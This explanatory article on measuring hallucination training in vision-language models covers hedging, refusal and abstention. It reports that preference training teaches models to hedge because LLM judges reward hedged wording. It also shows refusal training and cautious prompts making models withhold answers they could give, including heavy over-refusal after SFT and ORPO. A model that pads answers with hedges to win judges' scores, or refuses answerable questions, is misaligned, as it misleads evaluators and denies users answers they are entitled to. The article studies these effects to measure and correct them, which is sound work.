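- Each response ended with one of five filler sentences, such as a remark that the image captures the moment with clarity.

One original response said that no one was sitting on a bench and that the bench was empty. The restyled version used "appears to be" in both statements and added an opening and an ending. Three LLM judges then scored both versions of every response using the benchmark's instructions.

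| Judge | Original score | Restyled score | Rise | Originals flagged as hallucinated | Restyled responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 0.20 | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 0.17 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 0.17 | 63.5% | 60.4% |

All three score increases are statistically significant and large enough to matter when comparing models. Preference training raised the score of Sun and colleagues' smaller model by 0.29 on the same benchmark, although with a different judge.

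The change in the flags is much weaker evidence, because the drops amount to only three fewer flagged responses out of 96 for Gemini, one for Claude and three for GPT-5.5. The scale combines hallucination with informativeness, so much of the rise in score may have come from judges rating the longer responses as more informative.

The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from hedging, because every restyled response could gain an opening phrase and a filler sentence as well. Separating the two effects would take two more versions of each response, one with only the hedges and one with only the added padding.

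The rules hedged right and wrong statements alike, so readers could not use the hedges to tell which statements to doubt. Even if a judge should be more lenient towards a hedged error, because "there appears to be a dog" is a weaker claim than "there is a dog", it should also have given somewhat less credit for hedged correct answers.

### How hedging can pass into a trained model

If judges favour hedged wording, training on their preferences can teach a model to hedge. Liang and colleagues looked for this preference in VLFeedback, a large dataset in which GPT-4V rated responses from 12 VLMs. They compared preferred and rejected responses only where the word counts differed by at most 15%, so that length could not explain much of any difference in hedging.

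The preferred responses contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. "Appears to be" and its variants were 1.85 times as common in the preferred responses, while "might be" was only 1.15 times as common. The share of responses with at least one hedge differed less, at 60.6% for preferred responses and 55.5% for rejected ones, so most of the gap came from responses that hedged repeatedly.

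This correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4V preferred those responses because of the hedges. The responses came from different models, and the better models may have hedged more. The restyling experiment makes a direct effect more plausible, since it changed the wording while keeping the model and the facts the same.

Liang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on pairs labelled using these ratings and counted hedges in its output on three benchmarks. One of them, Object HalBench, scores image descriptions with CHAIR.

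| Benchmark | Hedges before | Hedges after | Ratio | Responses with a hedge, before | Responses with a hedge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 2.2 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 2.4 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 7.1 | 11% | 55% |
| All three | 1,874 | 4,263 | 2.3 | – | – |

The change is clearest on MMHal-Bench, because more than three quarters of the descriptions on the other two benchmarks already contained a hedge before training. Most MMHal-Bench questions are about specific details, such as the colour of an object or how many there are, and the untrained model usually answered them without hedging.

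The counts are totals, not rates per word, so they would rise if the trained model wrote longer responses with the same density of hedges. Length alone is unlikely to explain the rise on MMHal-Bench, where responses would have had to become about seven times as long, but it could explain much of the rise on the other benchmarks.

The list of hedges is also broad. It includes "slightly" and "relatively", which often describe degree rather than doubt, as in "a slightly open door", but leaving those two words out lowers the overall ratio only from 2.3 to 2.2. "Suggesting" and "indicating" are harder to classify, since they often introduce an inference about the scene.

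A more important limit is that the result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model. Liang and colleagues also don't give hedge counts for a model trained on the same responses with labels from another source, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from the judge's preferences and how much from training on other models' text.

The same training did improve the model on measures that ignore hedges. On AMBER, its CHAIR score, the share of mentioned objects that are wrong, fell from 7.7% to 5.8%, and its object coverage rose from 51.8% to 54.3%. The model also hedged more. Hedging can therefore increase alongside a real improvement, so a tester needs to measure the two separately.

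### Labelling pairs without a judge

Liang and colleagues propose replacing the judge's ratings with a grounding score, which they calculate from a VLM's internal state. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents this state as a combination of a few active "features" chosen from thousands. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, and one responds both to pictures of zebras and to the word "zebra".

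Their version, MA-SAE, divides the features into three groups. Thirty percent can respond only to the image, 30% only to text, and the remaining 40% to either. Part of the training objective encourages the shared features to respond to the same concept in both. Expressions such as "appears to be" and "might" tend to activate the text-only features, which the grounding score leaves out:

$$\text{grounding score} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

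Here $S_T$ is the set of shared features that the response activates, and $S_V$ is the set that the image activates. If a response activates 40 shared features and the image activates 30 of those, the score is 0.75. The response with the higher score becomes the preferred one.

Under these labels, preferred responses contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as rejected ones in length-matched pairs. Liang and colleagues then trained three VLMs on VLFeedback responses, labelling the same pairs once with GPT-4V's ratings and once with the grounding score. The table gives the results on AMBER.

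| Model and labels | CHAIR | Descriptions with a hallucination | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 7.7% | 35.6% | 51.8% |
| – GPT-4V ratings | 5.8% | 32.7% | 54.3% |
| – grounding score | 4.3% | 17.2% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, untrained | 6.6% | 30.8% | 51.8% |
| – GPT-4V ratings | 6.1% | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| – grounding score | 4.1% | 17.9% | 49.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, untrained | 7.5% | 62.4% | 71.2% |
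| – GPT-4V ratings | 7.9% | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| – grounding score | 6.9% | 57.4% | 72.5% |

The grounding score reduced hallucinations in all three models, but both LLaVA models also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. The new labels removed one bias in the wording but introduced a bias towards shorter descriptions, which probably caused this drop. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shorter response had the higher grounding score in 76% of pairs.

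When the model being trained generated the candidate responses itself, the responses in each pair were closer in length, and the preferred one was shorter in only 59% of pairs. With these pairs, coverage stayed within a point of the untrained model's for all three VLMs. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 23.8% of its descriptions, well below the untrained model's 35.6% but above the 17.2% in the table.

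Two other checks suggest that the method does more than shorten descriptions. Liang and colleagues found 442 AMBER images for which the two trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B had named the same correct objects. On those images, 15.8% of the descriptions from the version trained on grounding scores contained a hallucination, compared with 31.7% for the other version. They also took more than 2,000 correct captions and replaced one object in each with an absent but plausible one, such as a knife for a fork. The grounding score was higher for the correct caption in 88% to 91% of these pairs, depending on the VLM, while the LLM judge chose correctly in 79%. Style and length could not influence the choice because they were the same for both captions in a pair.

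The method ignores hedges, so a response that expresses doubt about a blurred object would get about the same grounding score as one that names it confidently. These labels therefore can't teach a model when to hedge. The evaluation also concentrates on objects, and Liang and colleagues leave errors about attributes and relationships to future work.

### When a hedge helps the reader

Removing every hedge would be a mistake. A model that is only allowed to assert a claim or omit it has no good way to report a partly legible word on a label. "It looks like aspirin, but the label is blurred" gives a blind user a probable answer and a reason to check it. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers that an honest response should express uncertainty.

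Hedged wording helps only if hedged claims are wrong more often than plain ones. Hedging is informative when a model hedges mainly its doubtful claims, and uniform when it hedges right and wrong claims alike. In the invented example below, two models each make 200 claims about the same images, get 20 wrong, and hedge 60.

| | Informative hedging | Uniform hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged claims that are wrong | 15 of 60 (25%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
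| Plain claims that are wrong | 5 of 140 (3.6%) | 14 of 140 (10%) |
| Errors that carry a hedge | 75% | 30% |
| Error rate if the checker drops hedged claims | 3.6% | 10% |
| Error rate if the checker accepts all hedged claims | 2.5% | 7% |
| Error rate with the hedges removed | 10% | 10% |

A reader who checks every hedged claim finds 15 of the 20 errors when the hedging is informative but only six when it is uniform. Checking the 60 claims hedged by the model that hedges uniformly is no better than checking 60 claims chosen at random.

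A checker that accepts all hedged claims makes both models look more accurate than they are. The uniform hedger's error rate appears to be 7%, although its hedges give the reader no information. The informative hedger's rate falls further, to 2.5%, even though both models made the same number of errors. This lower rate reflects better reporting of uncertainty rather than more accurate image recognition, and a fair evaluation would credit that reporting separately.

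The strength of the wording should also match the evidence. If claims with "probably" are wrong as often as claims with "possibly", the reader can't use the difference between them. With enough data, a tester can check this by calculating an error rate for each common hedging phrase.

### The hedge-removal test

The following procedure measures how much of a model's score depends on hedges, and whether the hedges are informative.

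1. Collect responses from the model before and after training, using the same images and prompts.
2. Write a list of expressions that signal doubt, such as "appears to be", "possibly" and "might be". Count words of degree, such as "slightly", separately. Check a sample by hand, because "a man appears in the doorway" isn't a hedge.
3. Report hedges per 100 words, the share of responses with at least one hedge, and the average length. If descriptions grow from 80 words with 1.2 hedges to 120 words with 2.4, the count has doubled, but the density has risen only from 1.5 to 2 per 100 words.
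4. Make a plain version of each response by removing the hedges and changing nothing else, so that "There may be a dog" becomes "There is a dog". Set aside phrases such as "a dog or possibly a fox", where removing the hedge would change the claim. Leave refusals as they are.
5. Score the original and plain versions with the same judge and instructions. Repeat this with a second judge, and don't tell either judge which version it is reading.
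6. Have people check the claims against the images without seeing the hedges. They should mark each claim as right, wrong or impossible to settle from the image, and the tester can then compare the error rates of hedged and plain claims.

The scores from step 5 divide the apparent improvement into two parts. Let $B$ and $A$ be the scores before and after training, and $B_0$ and $A_0$ the scores of the plain versions. Then

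$$A - B = (A_0 - B_0) + \big[(A - A_0) - (B - B_0)\big]$$

A gain in score has two parts, the improvement that remains when the hedges are removed and the change in how much the hedges add to the score. Suppose a model's MMHal-Bench score rises from 2.10 to 2.50 after training, while the same answers without hedges score 2.05 before and 2.20 after. Of the 0.40 gain, 0.15 remains without the hedges. The other 0.25 depends on them, because they added 0.05 before training and 0.30 after.

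That 0.25 may be deserved. A plain false claim is worse than a hedged one, so it's reasonable for the score to drop somewhat when the hedge is removed. If step 6 shows that hedged claims are wrong much more often than plain ones, the hedges usefully warn the reader and deserve some credit. If the error rates are about the same, the extra score rewards wording that doesn't help the reader.

A tester who can't run the full procedure can compare a judge's score with CHAIR and object coverage. If the judge's score rises while the other two stay the same, hedged wording may be the cause, although the model could also have improved on colours or counts, which CHAIR doesn't check.

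Comparing error rates requires a fair number of claims. With 60 hedged and 140 plain claims and an overall error rate of 10%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 9 percentage points in either direction. Three times as many claims would reduce that to about 5 points. These margins are valid only if the claims are independent. Claims about the same image are not, so the tester should estimate the actual margins by resampling whole images.

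## Comparing a model before and after hallucination training

Training against hallucination can change what a model perceives, how readily it answers and how it words its answers. Comparing the trained model with the original shows how large these changes are, but only if the two runs differ in nothing else. A fair comparison has seven steps:

1. Give both versions the same images, questions and prompts, with the same rule for choosing each token and the same limit on length.
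2. Run the original model twice, to see how much its responses vary without any training.
3. Have the same judge label all the responses without knowing which version wrote them.
4. Record what happened to each question, as well as the totals.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole images.
6. Repeat the test with an instruction that invites abstention, placed before the question and then after it.
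7. For descriptions, compare the versions at equal object coverage as well as at equal length.

The second step is useful even if the model always picks the most probable token, because small rounding differences can still change its output. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, processed the same 500 images in batches of 32 and again in batches of 16. Depending on the model, 397 to 500 captions were identical. The overall hallucination results barely changed, but a tester who counts individual changes could mistake this background variation for an effect of training.

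### Following each question

Totals can hide changes that cancel out. The table below covers the 200 answerable questions from the earlier invented example, assuming the tester tracked each one.

| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 115 | 3 | 22 | 140 |
| Wrong | 4 | 16 | 30 | 50 |
| Abstained | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Total after | 120 | 20 | 60 | 200 |

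Of the 52 new abstentions, 30 replaced wrong answers. The other 22 replaced right answers and are probably over-abstentions. Only four wrong answers became right, while three right answers became wrong, so there is no sign that the model reads images better.

The 22 questions are only probable cases of over-abstention because the original model may have answered correctly by luck, or the trained model may have lost the ability to answer. The tester can ask the trained model those questions again and tell it to give its best answer. If it gets 18 right, it could have answered those 18 the first time.

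Suresh and colleagues tracked responses this way on unanswerable questions. One training method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by only 4.2 percentage points, but 7.8% of its responses changed from answers to refusals and 3.6% changed from refusals to answers.

### Confidence intervals by image

Questions about the same image are not independent, so the tester should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole images. The tester randomly draws as many images as the test contains, allowing repeats, and keeps every question about each one. The tester then calculates the change in refusal rate, using the same draw for both versions of the model so that the comparison stays paired. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

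Suresh and colleagues used 10,000 draws for 900 questions about 176 images. DPO raised InternVL3-8B's refusal rate by 4.6 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 6.4, so the rise is small but clear. Another method raised it by 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.4, which is compatible with no effect.

### Training a model to refuse

The largest before-and-after changes come from training that is meant to produce refusals. Suresh and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples, using four methods:

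- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example responses.
- **DPO**, described earlier, uses preference pairs and a reference model.
- **ORPO** combines imitation with a term that favours the preferred response.
- **SimPO** uses preferences but no reference model.

Each version then responded to 900 unanswerable MoHoBench questions about images that were not in the training set, once with no added instruction and once with an instruction before the question to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence. The last three rows give the higher of the two rates of mixed responses.

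| Model and measure | Untrained | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, refusals | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B, refusals | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |
| InternVL3-2B, refusals with instruction | 40.9% | 99.7% | 75.1% | 99.1% | 48.2% |
| InternVL3-8B, refusals with instruction | 65.4% | 98.3% | 70.4% | 96.7% | 68.2% |
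| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals with instruction | 65.0% | 99.9% | 92.8% | 99.6% | 69.8% |
| InternVL3-2B, mixed responses | 1.8% | 30.8% | 6.3% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3-8B, mixed responses | 2.4% | 22.8% | 2.1% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mixed responses | 5.3% | 17.7% | 24.1% | 22.3% | 7.9% |

SFT and ORPO, the two methods that include imitation, made all three models refuse at least 83% of the questions even without an instruction. SimPO had little effect. DPO had a large effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but a small one on InternVL3-8B, and the paper doesn't explain why, so DPO's effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

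Some responses counted as refusals also attempted an answer. After ORPO, InternVL3-2B refused 755 of the 900 questions when it had no added instruction, but 299 of its responses were mixed in this way. Only 145 responses counted as attempted answers, so at least 154 of the mixed ones must have counted as refusals. Refusals with no attempted answer therefore made up between 51% and 67% of all responses, which is below the reported 83.9% but still well above the untrained model's 13.9%.

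At least 44% of the refusals that SFT added to Qwen2.5-VL-7B were on subjective or philosophical questions, where noticing missing visual detail is not the main skill. These questions make up 305 of the 900 in the test, and the model refused only 6.2% of them before SFT. After SFT, it refused 854 of the 900 questions. Even if it refused every question of the other kinds, it must have refused at least 259 of the subjective or philosophical ones, or 85%.

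The judge labelled all 854 of those refusals as evidence-based. Of the model's 312 refusals before training, it labelled 92 as generic. The trained model gives clearer reasons, but it may have learned a standard explanation rather than a better way of checking the image.

### Why the description test was too easy

Suresh and colleagues also asked each trained model to explain what was in each of the 176 test images. None of the 12 models ever refused. This shows that none of them refuses everything, but it is weak evidence about whether they over-abstain on hard answerable questions.

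A cautious model can respond to a description request by saying less. It can't do this when asked about the text on a sign, so it has to read the text, guess or abstain. The untrained models never refused the description request either, which suggests that even a cautious model has little reason to abstain from describing an image.

The trained models may also have learned when to refuse from the form of the question. Suresh and colleagues list categories for 5,000 of their training examples, and at least 4,958 of those belong to the same four types of unanswerable question as the test. A hard answerable question might resemble these types, but a request to explain an image does not.

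A description test could therefore miss a large drop in a model's ability to answer questions. Kim and colleagues' refusal training roughly halved InternVL3-2B's score on questions it should have answered, but a model with that fault might still describe all 176 images.

The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give a rough idea of the risk. After SFT, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 94.9% of the unanswerable questions. Suppose its sensitivity is 1.5, about what Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved on the exam questions in MM-AQA with the stricter prompt. It would then abstain on about 55% of answerable questions of similar kind and difficulty. To keep that figure below 5%, it would need a sensitivity of about 3.3. MoHoBench questions may be easier to recognize as unanswerable than those in MM-AQA, so the real false-abstention rate could be much lower than 55%. InternVL3-8B after DPO abstained on only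 31.1% of the unanswerable questions, and the same sensitivity of 1.5 would imply a false-abstention rate of about 2%.

The paper's second, harder control used 650 questions from MMMU, a university-level benchmark. The trained models' accuracy changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, and every confidence interval included zero. If a model had started refusing many of these questions, its accuracy would have dropped much further. But most MMMU questions are multiple choice, which encourages a model to choose an answer, and the paper doesn't report refusals on MMMU. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched set of answerable questions.

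### How much the prompt can change

Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as training. Suresh and colleagues gave the untrained models three instructions, placing each one before the question and then after it. The table shows the share of the 900 unanswerable questions that each model refused. The first result in each pair is for the instruction placed before the question.

| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
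|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Refuse if the evidence is insufficient | 40.9% / 33.3% | 65.4% / 57.3% | 65.0% / 79.9% |
| Refuse if the request is harmful | 27.1% / 24.2% | 32.9% / 26.8% | 33.1% / 32.3% |
| Refuse if the request should not be answered | 55.3% / 47.0% | 57.4% / 45.0% | 56.2% / 62.0% |

The evidence instruction alone raised InternVL3-8B's refusal rate by nearly 39 points, while DPO raised it by less than 5. A developer who made both changes at once could credit the training with an increase that came mostly from the prompt.

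The position of the instruction also affects refusal. Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered refusal by about 8 points in both InternVL3 models but raised it by about 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two teams testing the same pair of models could therefore report different effects of training if they put the instruction in different places.

An instruction can change many individual responses while barely changing the overall refusal rate. Placing the harm instruction before the question lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but 21.8% of its responses received a different label. Of all responses, 6.3% changed from an answer to a refusal and 7.9% from a refusal to an answer.

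Suresh and colleagues also changed the models' internal activations during text generation. They subtracted the average activation for questions a model answered from the average for those it refused, then added the difference at one layer. Refusal rose by 1.1 to 15.1 points across 21 combinations of model and prompt, and 20 of the 21 confidence intervals excluded zero. Each altered model refused none of 704 description requests, but this was the same kind of easy test.

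### Cautious instructions on answerable questions

MoHoBench can't show how an instruction affects a model's responses to questions it should answer. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) tested this with 2,000 questions each from the standard benchmarks VQA-v2, GQA (which covers objects and their relationships) and POPE. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that called the model "safe and cautious" and told it to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible.

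| Model | VQA-v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, cautious prompt | 32% | 28% | 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, cautious prompt | 13% | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision, ordinary prompt | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Phi-3-Vision, cautious prompt | 44% | 40% | 36% |

The table shows the share of questions each model abstained on. With the cautious prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B and Phi-3-Vision abstained on more than a quarter of the questions in every benchmark. Gupta and Chakraborty describe this as safety overriding vision, but their instruction is mainly about evidence. Suresh and colleagues' instruction about harm had a much weaker effect, so the demand for clear evidence probably matters more than the word "safe".

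Not all of these abstentions are over-abstentions, because Gupta and Chakraborty required only that the model had answered under the ordinary prompt, rightly or wrongly. They also searched for phrases such as "not visible", which miscounts some answers on POPE. When asked whether there was a car in one image, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No" under the ordinary prompt and "Not visible" under the cautious one. The two replies mean nearly the same thing, but the second counted as an abstention. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so the 56% figure may be considerably too high. The method also counted real failures, such as a reply of "Not visible" to a question about a fork that the model had previously said was there.

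A further experiment by Gupta and Chakraborty gives a rough estimate of how many abstentions were needless. They weakened the internal pattern associated with refusal but kept the cautious prompt. On VQA-v2, Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions fell from 32% to 9% of questions, while right answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong answers from 5% to 10%. Right answers therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the net drop in abstentions. On GQA, abstentions also fell by 23 points, but right answers rose by only 10 points and wrong answers by 13, so much of the model's caution on that dataset had been sensible.

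Gupta and Chakraborty also argue that the models could still see the answers they withheld. They blurred each image and measured how this changed the score of the first token the model had generated. The image affected that token in both abstentions and answers. In an abstention, though, the first token begins the refusal, such as "Not" in "Not visible". The measurement therefore shows that the image influenced the refusal, but not that the model had the right answer available. The right answers that returned when the refusal pattern was weaker are better evidence that it did.

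### Ordinary hallucination training

Most hallucination training has a different aim from the refusal training above. Its preference pairs usually compare two descriptions or answers, one with fewer errors, and contain few refusals. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, saying that existing preference training for VLMs focuses on answer quality, while teaching refusal with supervised fine-tuning alone often leads to over-refusal. A high refusal rate after refusal training is therefore weak evidence about the effects of ordinary hallucination training.

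Lee provides the most detailed evidence on ordinary training, from four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other teams trained with preferences. RLAIF-V was trained on ratings from open-source models, CHAIR-DPO on CHAIR scores, and CSR on the model's own ratings, adjusted by a separate measure of how well the text matched the image. HA-DPO is Zhao and colleagues' method, described earlier. The table gives results for descriptions of 500 images and for the hardest third of POPE, where the absent objects in the questions are ones that often appear alongside objects in the image. POPE recall is the share of present objects for which the model answered "yes", calculated here from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

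| Model | CHAIR | Object coverage | Words per caption | POPE accuracy | POPE "yes" answers | POPE recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 14.4% | 80.5% | 89.7 | 85.1% | 43.9% | 79.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93.4 | 81.7% | 34.6% | 66.3% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 77.6 | 84.8% | 42.3% | 77.1% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.1 | 85.1% | 43.7% | 78.8% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 83.5 | 83.7% | 41.2% | 74.9% |

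All four versions hallucinated less and mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. Object coverage, which Lee calls recall, fell from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%.

On POPE, training mostly changed how willing the models were to say "yes". RLAIF-V became much more willing to say "no". It correctly rejected about 97% of the absent objects, up from 91%, but recognized only 66.3% of the present ones, down from 79.0%. If "no" is treated as the cautious response, its criterion moved from about −0.27 to −0.74, while its sensitivity rose from about 2.16 to 2.32, a difference small enough to be chance. Lee reached a similar conclusion without assuming normal distributions, by shifting the original model's threshold until it said "yes" as often as each trained model. The shifted model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained model's in every case, and the two gave the same answer to at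 least 94% of the questions.

Sun and colleagues' smaller model, described earlier, also said "yes" less often after preference training. But CSR's POPE results hardly changed, even though its descriptions lost more than 14 points of coverage. CSR could still recognize objects when asked about them directly but left out more when describing an image.

The form of the training data may explain part of this difference. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one type of preference pair at a time. For most types, this mainly affected benchmarks with similarly structured questions. Tests should therefore include yes/no questions, open questions and description tasks, because caution learned in one format may not show in another.

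Preference training doesn't always make a model more cautious. Lee also tested a fifth version, POVID, which had slightly higher coverage than the original's (81.4%) and answered "yes" more often on POPE. But its hallucination rate in the 500 descriptions fell by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues' model trained on GPT-4V ratings is a better counterexample, since its coverage on AMBER rose while its CHAIR score fell.

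### Controlling for length and coverage

A shorter description gives a model fewer chances to make a mistake, which is a reason to compare two versions at the same length. Capping the number of tokens doesn't ensure equal length, because a model can stop well before the cap. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) tested a change to the model's attention that cut the average caption by more than half, to just under 30 words, and lowered object coverage from 78% to 70%. The altered model still wrote shorter captions than the original under fixed token limits.

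Matching the actual word count can also mislead. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's, but they named 2.2 kinds of object on average instead of 3.2. Lee therefore matched the versions on coverage. At every step, the original model received a fixed boost to the probability of ending its caption, large enough to bring its coverage down to that of the trained model. The share of the improvement that early stopping could reproduce is

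$$s = 1-\frac{H_{\text{stop}}-H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}}$$

where $H_{\text{before}}$ and $H_{\text{after}}$ are the CHAIR scores before and after training, and $H_{\text{stop}}$ is the original model's score when it stops early. For RLAIF-V, the three scores are 14.4%, 3.4% and about 7.6%, so $s$ is about 61%. Early stopping could reproduce roughly 6.7 of the 11 points of improvement, and about 4.3 points remained.

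Across two sets of 500 images, Lee found that early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, while matching the word count reproduced 0% to 22%. A tester who controlled only for length would have attributed nearly all of the improvement to better perception.

These percentages measure how much of the reduction in score an untrained model could achieve by mentioning fewer objects. They don't mean that training taught the models to stop early, since the trained models' captions stayed long. When Lee made the three trained models write longer captions, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, mostly because they repeated objects they had already named.

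The three trained models had dropped mainly doubtful objects, but they had also lost a good deal of correct information. On the second set of images, about 60% of the kinds of object that only the original model named were hallucinations, compared with 27% of all the kinds it named. The other 40% or so were really in the images.

RLAIF-V is the clearest example of a model becoming both more cautious and better at using the image. Lee took the original model's captions and measured how likely each trained model was to produce the same object words. On average, RLAIF-V training made words for real objects about 15 times less likely and words for hallucinated objects about 1,000 times less likely. Most of that difference disappeared when Lee substituted a different image, so it depended on what was in the picture. The other three models had much smaller differences, which showed no sign of depending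 on the image.

All of these results come from one base model, LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, and one description prompt. Lee cites three other studies, including one of Qwen2.5-VL, that found captions became less informative after training, so the loss of coverage is probably not limited to LLaVA-1.5.

### Accuracy on other questions

A model can lose coverage without losing accuracy on other tasks. Lee also tested the four trained models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require the image, and found no significant change in accuracy for any of them. However, a model has little opportunity to refuse when the questions are multiple-choice.

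Fazli and colleagues report less reassuring results, but they tested six methods that change how a finished model generates text. Only some of these methods produced the "risk suppression" described earlier, and two tended to make descriptions both more detailed and less accurate. Of 18 combinations of model and method, only two improved fine-grained perception on MMStar by more than 1 point, and most made it worse. One method lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on science and technology questions by 10.4 points while raising it on mathematics by 6.4. Fazli and colleagues exclude training and preference optimization from their conclusions, so their results are useful for deciding what to look for in a trained model but aren't evidence that training has the same effects.

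### Too cautious, or still too ready to answer?

Hallucination training may make models withhold too much. The evidence is strongest for supervised training on refusals, where refusal rates came close to 100% and Kim and colleagues measured a large loss on ordinary questions. For ordinary hallucination training, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that several models mentioned fewer objects or answered "yes" less often, and that some of what they withheld was correct.

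The other reading is that most models still answer too readily, so some added caution is welcome. Without training or instructions, the models that Suresh and colleagues tested tried to answer between 65% and 86% of the unanswerable questions, and InternVL3-8B still tried to answer 69% of them after DPO. On VAD-R, models given only the question recognized fewer than one in six unanswerable questions on average. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) similarly found that, on yes/no questions, models often answered "yes" when asked about objects that had been masked out of images from their own training data.

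Both readings can be right, because they apply to different models and kinds of training. A model that answers almost everything can become somewhat more cautious while losing few correct answers, since the first answers it withholds tend to be its worst. It loses more correct answers as its refusal rate on unanswerable questions approaches 100%. For flat refusals, the second reading better fits most models that haven't been trained against hallucination, and the first is a serious concern after heavy refusal training.

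None of the studies cited here counts refusals on hard answerable questions before and after ordinary hallucination training, although such a test may exist. Lee allowed only "yes" or "no" answers on POPE, and description tasks give a model little reason to refuse. Liang and colleagues found that hedging can increase after DPO, but a model that hedges still answers the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B and the four trained versions are all public, so anyone with a balanced set of questions could run this test.

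## Training a model to refuse only when it should

Refusal training can teach a model which questions it can't answer, but it can also teach the model that refusing is usually a good response. The model then refuses questions it could have answered. How much this happens depends largely on how the training data treat questions the model should answer.

### Why refusal spreads to answerable questions

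A simplified example shows the cause. Suppose training can change only one number, $b$, which starts at 0 and is added to the log-odds of refusing on every input. In the notation of the earlier DPO loss, $\rho(\text{refusal})-\rho(\text{answer})=b$ for every answer, right or wrong. DPO increases $\rho$ for the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so its effect on $b$ depends on which of them is a refusal.

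| Preferred response | Rejected response | $\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$ | Push on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Wrong answer | $b$ | Up, with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta b)$ |
| Correct answer | Refusal | $-b$ | Down, with strength $\beta\,\sigma(\beta b)$ |
| Correct answer | Wrong answer | 0 | None |

If the data contain $n_r$ pairs of the first kind and $n_a$ of the second, the two pushes cancel when $n_r\,\sigma(-\beta b)=n_a\,\sigma(\beta b)$, which gives

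$$b^{*}=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{n_r}{n_a}$$

If a refusal is preferred in as many pairs as a correct answer, $b^{*}$ is 0 and the general tendency to refuse does not change. If a refusal is preferred in twice as many pairs and $\beta=0.1$, $b^{*}$ is about 6.9, which multiplies the odds of refusing by 1,024. A model that used to refuse 1% of answerable questions would then refuse about 91% of them. If there are no pairs in which a correct answer is preferred to a refusal, there is no balance point, and $b$ keeps rising as long as training continues.

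Training the model to imitate example responses has a similar effect. Each refusal in the data pushes $b$ up and each answer pushes it down, until the model's average probability of refusing equals the share of refusals in the data.

Real training rarely goes this far, because developers stop after a few passes through the data and a real model can also adjust its answers to what is in each image and question. Those adjustments teach it to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In signal-detection terms, $b$ moves only the criterion. Balancing the pairs stops the criterion from drifting but doesn't by itself improve sensitivity.

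### Finding out what the model knows

Before building the pairs, a developer has to decide which questions the model should refuse. For answerable questions, that depends on that particular model's limits, which developers usually find by asking it each question several times.

Wang and colleagues published InBoL, an early method of this kind, in December 2024. They took questions about everyday photographs, named entities and school science, and sampled several answers to each from LLaVA-1.5. They used the share of correct answers as the model's confidence. A language model rechecked answers that didn't match the reference text, since a right answer can use different words. Wang and colleagues also added the mismatched and GPT-4o-written unanswerable questions described earlier, and set the model's confidence on these to 0.

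They then sorted the questions into three groups and built preference pairs for each.

| Confidence | Group | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Known | Correct answer over refusal |
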